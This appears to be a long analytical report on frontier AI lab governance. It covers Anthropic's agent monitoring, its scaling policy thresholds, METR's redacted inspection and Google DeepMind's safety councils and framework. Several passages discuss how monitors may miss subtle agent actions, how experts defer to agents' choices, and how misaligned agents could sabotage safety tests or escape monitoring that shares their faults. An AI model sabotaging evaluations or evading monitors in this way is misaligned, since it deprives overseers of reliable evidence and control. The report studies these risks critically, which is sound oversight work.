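About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. One monitoring system checks each action before the agent carries it out, and can block it. The system made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The 50 or so most serious go to a human reviewer.

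People therefore read about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. That may be enough if the automated checks rank the worst cases highest, but people will probably never see a subtle case that the checks rank low.

A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor often misses it when they do. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones and publishing how many the monitor catches.

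Human supervision may also be weaker than it sounds. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the company's Alignment team, which is not part of the institute, asked 50 professional analysts to carry out a realistic statistical analysis with a Claude agent. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour at a decision with more than one reasonable answer. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They may have had no strong reason to resist, since the alternatives were defensible. But if Anthropic's researchers behave similarly, Claude may be making some of the decisions in work that humans officially supervise.

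### Computing power for safety

For the third measure, Anthropic added up the computing power it used for AI research from July 13 to 20. About 6% went to safety work, and the share was 12% in research that AI carried out itself.

Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classified work that advances safety and capability equally as capability work. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model, so 6% of the computing power could support much more than 6% of the researchers. But a single week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose the week. One large training run could change the percentage a lot.

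The share will be more informative once there are several years of figures. If Anthropic keeps publishing them and does not change how it counts, outsiders will be able to see whether the share for safety stays flat or falls while AI speeds up capability research.

### Findings against the company's interest

An in-house institute is more believable if it sometimes publishes results that the company would prefer to avoid. The 6% figure is one example, because Anthropic presents itself as putting safety first and a critic can easily quote the number against it.

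In October, the economists found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as agents took on more work. By August, agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hiring managers increasingly favoured independence and judgement over technical expertise. Anthropic may have had other reasons to hire experienced people, so the pattern does not prove that AI reduced the share of junior hires. The finding is still awkward for an AI company to publish about itself, and it bears on the question, from the institute's agenda, of how people will become experts if AI does the work that used to train them.

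The study also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. However, Wilmers and colleagues also found that staff wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted AI, which would help sell the technology.

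None of these publications argues that Anthropic should delay a particular model or give up a source of income. The finding most damaging to the product, that experts tend to follow whatever the agent prefers, came from the Alignment team. This is not evidence that anyone suppressed the institute's work, and the institute is less than a year old, so it has had little time to build a record. But its most inconvenient results so far have been figures that the company can explain, and it has not yet had to publish a conclusion that would require the company to act.

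### Letting outsiders check

Without the institute, the public would know much less about how far AI has taken over AI research, because no outsider can count the agents on Anthropic's platform or sample its Slack messages. Some outside experts take this kind of evidence very seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR estimated that Anthropic's researchers might now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

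 She called the estimate very uncertain, but noted that it was close to the roughly twelvefold gain that staff reported informally.

In a pilot programme, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR analyse about 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026, using a tool that protects users' privacy. The researchers chose their own questions, and Anthropic published the combined data from each project. Anthropic kept some contractual rights to review the work, though it wanted its partners to have as much independence as possible. The programme partly solves the problem with OpenAI's economic research, where only OpenAI holds the data. However, it covers how customers use Claude, not how Anthropic builds it.

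Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the three measures. How much the public learns will depend on what these evaluators are allowed to publish. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

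## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and METR's inspection

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of such research, and the company takes on further duties once it decides that its models have reached it.

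### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May of that year, was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop, even if its competitors did not.

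Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8 and keeps the new approach. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to achieve regardless of what other companies do, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

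Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors are doing:

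| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model past the threshold for automated AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To delay until its own protection matches or exceeds theirs |
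| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic makes no promise about the case in which several labs are close together and at least one of them is careless. This is the case it was worried about when it rewrote the policy, and the one in which a pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but does not commit to it. It also concedes that it will often not know which situation it is in, because labs see little of each other's safeguards.

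GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* slightly favours a company being honest about its constraints over keeping a commitment it won't follow in practice. Its analysts also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, since any lab can make Anthropic's argument. If each company promises to be careful only when the others are, they can all continue at full speed without breaking a promise. OpenAI's framework already includes a similar exception for when rivals are careless.

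### Reports and goals in place of fixed controls

The 2025 policy relied on AI Safety Levels, sets of technical and operational safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its current safeguards, but it has stopped listing controls for future models because it considers such lists too rigid. It now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For example, if a model could help a science graduate build a known chemical or biological weapon, the developer should argue convincingly that the model won't make its customers, or anyone who steals it, much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

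A good argument can cover dangers that a list leaves out, but it is harder to check. An outsider can see whether a company has installed a particular lock, while experts can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic recognizes this problem and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

Anthropic took on two new duties in exchange. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models and explaining why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify going ahead. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic describes these goals as public targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

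The Risk Reports cover internal deployment as well as products. They must include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. This is a strength because a lab may use a model for a long time before releasing it. GovAI judged the reports and roadmap valuable for transparency, but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

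### Who applies the policy

The Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, runs the policy day to day. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, proposes changes to the policy and makes judgement calls about what its wording means.

Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can proceed. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the internal criticism after that decision.

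The board and the Trust must both approve the report only if Anthropic concludes that the whole industry is imposing a high level of risk, and its case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that its own models add little to that risk. A second opinion is sensible here, because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting. But Amodei and McCandlish decide how to make the case in the first place.

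The Trust is a separate body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees had no financial stake and gave them the power to elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. That is potentially their strongest power, since a majority of the board can replace the chief executive. The scaling policy gives the trustees narrower rights. They receive regular briefings, and since April 2026 they can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The board has to consult them on changes to the policy but does not need their consent.

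Employees provide another check, since at least 200 of them receive each Risk Report unredacted. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. About once a year, an outside organization also reviews whether the company has followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

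### The acceleration threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be reached in two ways. One is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other, which led to the dispute in November, is "dramatic acceleration". It has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen, in the absence of significant help from AI. A sustained rate is one that lasted at least three generations of models.
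- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to AI doing research or engineering, so that if the trend continues, progress is likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the computing power it uses for training and the efficiency of its methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years would bring 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the company would have to improve by roughly 81 times in a single year to meet the condition, not 18 times.

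In this example, if computing power still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of improvement at the old rate. AI therefore has to triple the speed at which researchers improve their methods to double the overall speed of progress.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision settled a question that had divided people in its discussions: whether the threshold is met if progress would have slowed by half without AI, and AI has only kept it at its old speed. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling out the help from AI. The reasoning is sound for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, but the decision also made the threshold harder to reach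 when the company's own estimates were getting close to it.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's plan is to:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-equipped attackers;
- keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess Claude's behaviour systematically, including by examining its internal workings and testing whether the assessments themselves can catch a misaligned model;
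- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish Risk Reports on this work and have at least one disinterested outside expert review them.

These plans summarize promises made elsewhere in the policy and the roadmap, so some of them are only goals. Anthropic makes a firmer commitment to outside review. If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give a reviewer a nearly complete copy. The promises to delay also apply only to models past this threshold, but reaching it does not by itself require the company to stop anything.

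### Anthropic's position before the inspection

METR had already judged in May 2026 that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Besides doubting the staff survey, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, a better model can't score much higher.

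*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below the threshold of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the public report would probably have concluded that the threshold was still some way off.

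In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What METR could see

METR published its main assessment the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

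METR called its access "unprecedented", as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The material included measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

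One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict of interest review the person's work. METR also pointed out that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in the future. It published its criticism anyway, but the risk is hard to avoid when an inspector needs a company's permission for access.

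Anthropic also narrowed the inspection while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached a conclusion. The figure Anthropic published in September, about 6% for safety, is therefore still based on the company's own count.

### How METR reached "about twice"

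Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the pace of an earlier period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The public part of the evidence uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's method of combining many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, dating each by when most employees got access.

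Mowshowitz observes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. Including the internal models made a lasting change of pace more convincing and raised the estimate to 1.9 times, from roughly 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic system card.

The 95% confidence interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It accounts for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or assumptions about how hard the tests are. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well.

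Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. The index therefore supports the view that progress has accelerated, but it can't show on its own that the pace has doubled. METR also relied on other evidence, most of which is secret.

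METR also warned that it had measured tasks with clear answers. A model can improve faster at fixing a defined bug than at deciding which program is worth writing.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR confidently ruled out the explanation that Anthropic had begun to increase its training computing power faster than before. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR described this judgement as substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the answer.

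In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. The staff's estimate that they worked about twelve times as fast came from informal Slack polls in which they voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

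AI was mostly helping people do research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. But some researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

METR's finding about bottlenecks matters most for the future, because Anthropic's threshold depends on whether progress will keep accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is weaker than evidence that no bottleneck exists. Anthropic's own studies have described agents waiting for people to answer them and code piling up faster than people could review it. METR may have had good reason to think the company could overcome such limits, but Anthropic redacted the details of the analysis.

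### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended significantly on it. At the top of the report, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

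This kind of disclosure prevents a company from quietly cutting the inconvenient parts of a report, because readers know where the gaps are. METR could also still publish its highest-level conclusions freely. But readers cannot tell whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR completely might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

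Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster, an explanation METR recorded without endorsing. The reason is commercial, but it could also be about safety, since publishing methods for faster AI research might speed up a company with weaker safeguards. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The explanation is weaker when the reader is a public body. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted version. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard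 to verify, and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. If the committee promised confidentiality, it could read the full report without publishing anything a rival could copy. Leaks would still be a risk, but Anthropic did not offer even a limited reading.

Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions if the alternative was no report. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress use its legal power to demand the evidence.

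### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In the registration document for its planned share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra quoted the phrase on November 6 and argued, based on METR's report and the text of the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, and had neither taken part in the assessment nor seen the redacted evidence.

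The case for Cotra's reading is that METR found progress at around twice its earlier rate and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, while the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic has since said it broadly agrees with both findings. It also doesn't have to wait for a full year of data, because the threshold covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

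But "around twice" is not precise enough for a threshold of exactly two. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year on the index between March 2024 and October 2025, an invented figure that keeps the ratios simple. METR's estimate would mean they have since gained about 19 points a year, with a confidence interval from 15 to 28. If 10 was the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, the threshold is 20, and Anthropic is either just below it or over it.

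The threshold may also be higher than 20. METR noted that the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company had gained 12 points a year over three earlier generations of models, the threshold would be 24, and a pace of 19 would fall well short.

Anthropic's wording appears to require that progress also be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. If progress has gone from 10 points a year to 20, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI added 8 points. Without AI, Anthropic would be gaining 12 points a year, and its actual pace is only about 1.7 times that. METR's central figures could therefore meet the historical comparison but fail this one. Cotra summarizes the condition using only the historical comparison.

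Finally, the threshold concerns capabilities in general, while METR measured well-specified tasks. If models are improving more slowly at open-ended work, their overall progress may not have doubled.

On the public evidence, Anthropic could defend either answer. Its phrase "may imminently meet" describes this uncertainty reasonably but is less useful for deciding what to do. A warning is most valuable before the danger is certain, so METR's judgement that the July models had plausibly crossed the line is a good reason for the company to act as though they had.

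### Why a doubling may be more serious than it sounds

Cotra thinks that a doubling of progress requires a much larger speed-up in the work of researchers, and derives it in three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, doubling the output while experiments stay the same takes four times the labour. A speed-up of two to three times therefore takes about four to nine times as much.
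3. Each discovery makes the next one harder, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. After several months of faster progress, they need still more help to keep up the pace, perhaps about ten times.

The answer is sensitive to the second step. If labour accounted for two-thirds of the result instead of half, the same improvement in methods would need only about three to five times as much labour.

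In the policy, Anthropic also distinguishes researchers' productivity from the rate of progress. Researchers can become much more productive without the company reaching its threshold, but a company that reaches it has probably already made large changes to how it does research.

Cotra's larger worry is that the gains will compound, with each model helping to build the next one sooner. A simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation holds only if no serious bottleneck appears, and Anthropic has redacted the details that outsiders would need to judge how likely a bottleneck is.

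### What depends on who decides

Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met. Neither METR nor a government can make that decision. The Trust can demand an outside review but has no stated power to declare the threshold met. McCandlish interprets the wording, and he and Amodei make the final judgement about the risk assessment.

Deciding that the threshold had been crossed would make outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted Risk Report. The reviewer would receive everything except what Anthropic had to withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer would also have to publish its opinion of both the redactions and the argument. Anthropic already gave METR much of this voluntarily in 2026, so the public might not notice much difference at first. But Anthropic can withdraw from a voluntary inspection or narrow it, as it did with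 the check on computing power.

Even compulsory review might not make the hidden evidence public. The policy forbids reviewers from disclosing confidential information, including intellectual property, which is the kind of material Anthropic removed from METR's report.

The effect on the promise to delay would also be limited. The rule for a company in the lead covers a model that passes the threshold and that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which is close to how Anthropic described its plans to investors. But the rule also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, so Anthropic could fully accept Cotra's reading and still conclude that it had no duty to slow down.

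In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) judge how far AI has taken over a lab's research by who has authority over that research, rather than by its speed. The paper, written for Apollo Research, which also tests models for the labs, divides the transfer of work to AI into three parts: carrying out the research, reviewing it, and making decisions about it. A company could double its pace while people still made every important decision, or hand decisions over to AI without reaching Anthropic's threshold.

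Pistillo and colleagues find that AI does most of the work and much of the review. They calculate from Anthropic's monitoring figures that people review at most about 0.0001% of agent activity, or about one transcript in a million.

They are less consistent about who makes decisions. In their summary, they treat the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude leads as a sign that decisions about safety and deployment are increasingly passing to AI. But on the scale used for that figure, "leading" a task still involves human supervision, and they later say that people, including Responsible Scaling Officers and chief executives, continue to make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop.

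McCandlish and Amodei therefore make the final decision, but they increasingly have to rely on evidence that AI helped produce. An agent may design a safety test, run it and summarize the results, and another may check the summary before McCandlish or Amodei sees it. Pistillo and colleagues warn that misaligned agents could sabotage the tests and pass their own faults on to the models they help train. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says developers past the threshold should consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence, but it has not promised to meet that standard unilaterally.

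Pistillo and colleagues want companies to use a common set of measures to report to governments how much review and decision-making they have handed to AI. Officials could then compare labs and track changes over time, without waiting for each company to decide that it has crossed a threshold it set for itself.

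## Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and research on life after AGI

Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models and belongs to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to go public in 2026. Holding back a Gemini model also affects Google's other businesses. Some of the people overseeing the lab's preparation for AGI are employed outside it.

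In August 2026, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, said this would let Hassabis concentrate on "actively shaping the future of AGI", according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai, took over daily operations. He oversees frontier research, Gemini's development and the Gemini app, so one executive is responsible for both the research and the product that depends on it.

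*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to co-found a public benefit corporation that would automate research. Dean told The New York Times that working outside a public company let his team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. He was describing his own venture, but a safety team at a public company faces the same constraint when it wants to delay a profitable model.

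### The councils

Google divides oversight among at least five bodies:

| Body | Who sits on it | What it reviews | Stated role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility | Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations | Advises teams; its decisions "inform releases" |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist | Extreme risks from future AGI | Recommends safety measures |
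| Trust & Compliance Council | A Google council, outside Google DeepMind | Plans for handling dangerous abilities | Could approve those plans under the 2025 rules |
| Launch Review forum | A Google DeepMind forum | Model launches | Approves releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Advises management and the board |

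The named leaders come from Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a web page as it stood in March 2026, before the reshuffle.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes only one of the five, the Launch Review forum, as approving model releases, so that forum can presumably block a release by withholding approval. The Responsibility and Safety Council gets involved earlier, when its members review the first ethics and safety assessments of a new ability and advise the developers. They later examine test results. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a statement to an international reporting scheme, uses the phrase "inform releases", which could describe either a veto or advice that the forum is free to ignore.

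Legg's AGI Safety Council has a less definite power than the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google DeepMind (2025) described Legg's council as analysing AGI risk and making recommendations, in close cooperation with the other council.

### Who approves a response plan

For a time, Google's Frontier Safety Framework gave three of the councils a formal part in decisions. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) set "alert thresholds" to identify models that may soon reach a dangerous level of ability. When a model reached one, staff would analyse the risk and write a response plan, usually consisting of safeguards. The plan would be "reviewed and approved by appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council.

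This wording leaves Google much choice. "Such as" allows approval by a body not on the list. "And/or" allows one council to approve a plan that the other two have not seen or that they oppose. Google also did not specify who decides which council is appropriate. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, gives the decision to the chief executive or someone he designates.

If a model had reached a dangerous level, a separate rule allowed Google to make it generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" had accepted the safety case for the model's safeguards. Google did not name this body, which could block a release by rejecting the safety case.

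Google removed the councils' names seven months later, in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and has since referred to "the appropriate governance function". It also removed a sentence saying that a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold until adequate safeguards were available.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, appears to be the current text. It was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's list in late July. Its one-paragraph governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". A member of GovAI's team, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objected that Google still doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

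Google's February progress report partly fills the gap by naming the Launch Review forum. But the framework published two months later doesn't mention it, so a reader can't tell whether the forum is the "governance function" that must accept a safety case.

### What the framework requires

Version 3.1 has two kinds of capability threshold. A model at a Critical Capability Level could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. A Tracked Capability Level, new in this version, marks a risk of significant but not severe harm. The thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. Harmful manipulation means changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, on a scale that could cause severe harm. OpenAI set no threshold for manipulation in its 2025 framework.

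Suppose a new Gemini model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks. Engineers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and checking who its users are, then try to break those safeguards. Staff assess the remaining risk and write a safety case. The governance function must accept both before the model goes to outside users. If later incidents change the risk assessment, staff revise the safety case and resubmit it.

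These safeguards against misuse are a condition for releasing the model, but not for using it inside Google or developing it further. If a model can accelerate AI research, Google must also approve its "high-risk internal deployments", such as using it to automate research or build security systems. Further development of a model at any critical level depends only on protecting its weights, and Google may accept weaker protection than it recommends if it considers that protection adequate. Unlike OpenAI's framework, version 3.1 does not explicitly require a halt to development.

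Google may also conclude that releasing a model would add little risk if another company already offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar exceptions, but Google, unlike OpenAI, does not promise to announce when it uses its exception or to stay more protective than the rival.

Google also changed its threshold for faster AI research. In version 2.0, the threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Since version 3.0, it has covered only a model that "has been used" this way, and it gives no figure. Taken literally, the new wording means that a model cannot reach the threshold until the acceleration has happened. Anthropic's threshold includes a figure and also counts expected acceleration.

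### The levels of AGI

Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, proposed a scale in 2023 that treats AGI as a matter of degree. It compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill:

- **Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled adult.
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- **Expert:** at least as good as the top 10%.
- **Virtuoso:** at least as good as the top 1%.
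- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

The researchers rated narrow systems separately from general ones. They rated AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system, as superhuman at its one task, predicting the shapes of proteins. A general system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging because it was competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most.

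For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved FrontierMath problems that would defeat nearly all skilled adults, so it is at least a Virtuoso in mathematics. Its 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the test of ordinary computer work, is harder to place because it is not a percentile. An evaluator would have to give the same tasks to skilled office workers to convert it, and would also need to test how well Astra learns a new skill. Competent is a cautious rating for Astra as a general system, and better evidence on office work and learning could justify Expert.

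The scale avoids the argument over whether AGI has "arrived", but a single level hides large differences between a system's abilities. A model rated Competent overall could still be a Virtuoso at breaking into computers. Google does not use the scale in its Frontier Safety Framework, where a company's duties depend on particular dangerous abilities.

### The April 2025 paper on technical safety

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper on how to build AGI safely. It was concerned with systems at the scale's fourth level, which it considered possible by 2030. Fortune (2025) noted that the authors, again including Legg, warned of "severe harm" and even human extinction without explaining specifically how AGI might cause it. They divided the risks into four kinds:

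- **Misuse:** a person uses the system to do harm, for example by attacking a power grid.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does something its developers did not intend, such as deceiving them.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing it, perhaps because it lacks information about the situation.
- **Structural risks:** harm results from how many people, organisations and AI systems interact, with no single one at fault.

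Each kind needs a different remedy. A filter that blocks requests for malware doesn't protect against a model that acts on its own, and a perfectly obedient model will help a criminal unless something stops it.

The paper proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that does what its developers want. This becomes difficult when people can no longer judge the model's work, so the paper suggests using other AI systems to help find flaws in that work. Google DeepMind also describes a related technique, called MONA, which aims to keep a model's long-term plans understandable to people.

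The second line is meant for cases where the first has failed. The company treats the model somewhat like an employee it doesn't trust, limiting its access, monitoring its actions and stopping anything suspicious. The two lines are useful together only if they don't fail for the same reason. For example, an AI monitor that shares the model's faults may overlook the behaviour it is supposed to catch.

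Google included the second line in version 2.0 of its framework. A developer could argue either that a model was incapable of seriously undermining human control, or that automated monitoring would catch it if it tried. If neither argument held, the model had reached a second danger level, for which Google had no safeguard ready and listed only "future work". Google removed that second level in version 3.1 and made the first a Tracked Capability Level, the category for significant rather than severe harm. But it also gave the first level more force. The whole approach to misalignment was only illustrative in version 3.0, whereas a model that reaches this level now needs regular risk assessments that include high-risk internal use.

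The paper leaves much work to governance. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and treats many mistakes as manageable through ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release. Structural risks depend on institutions and competition that no single lab controls. Technical safeguards also help society much less if other developers don't adopt them. Legg told Axios (*It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says*, 2025) that AGI "can and should be regulated" and described the paper as a starting point for discussion.

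### Research on life after AGI

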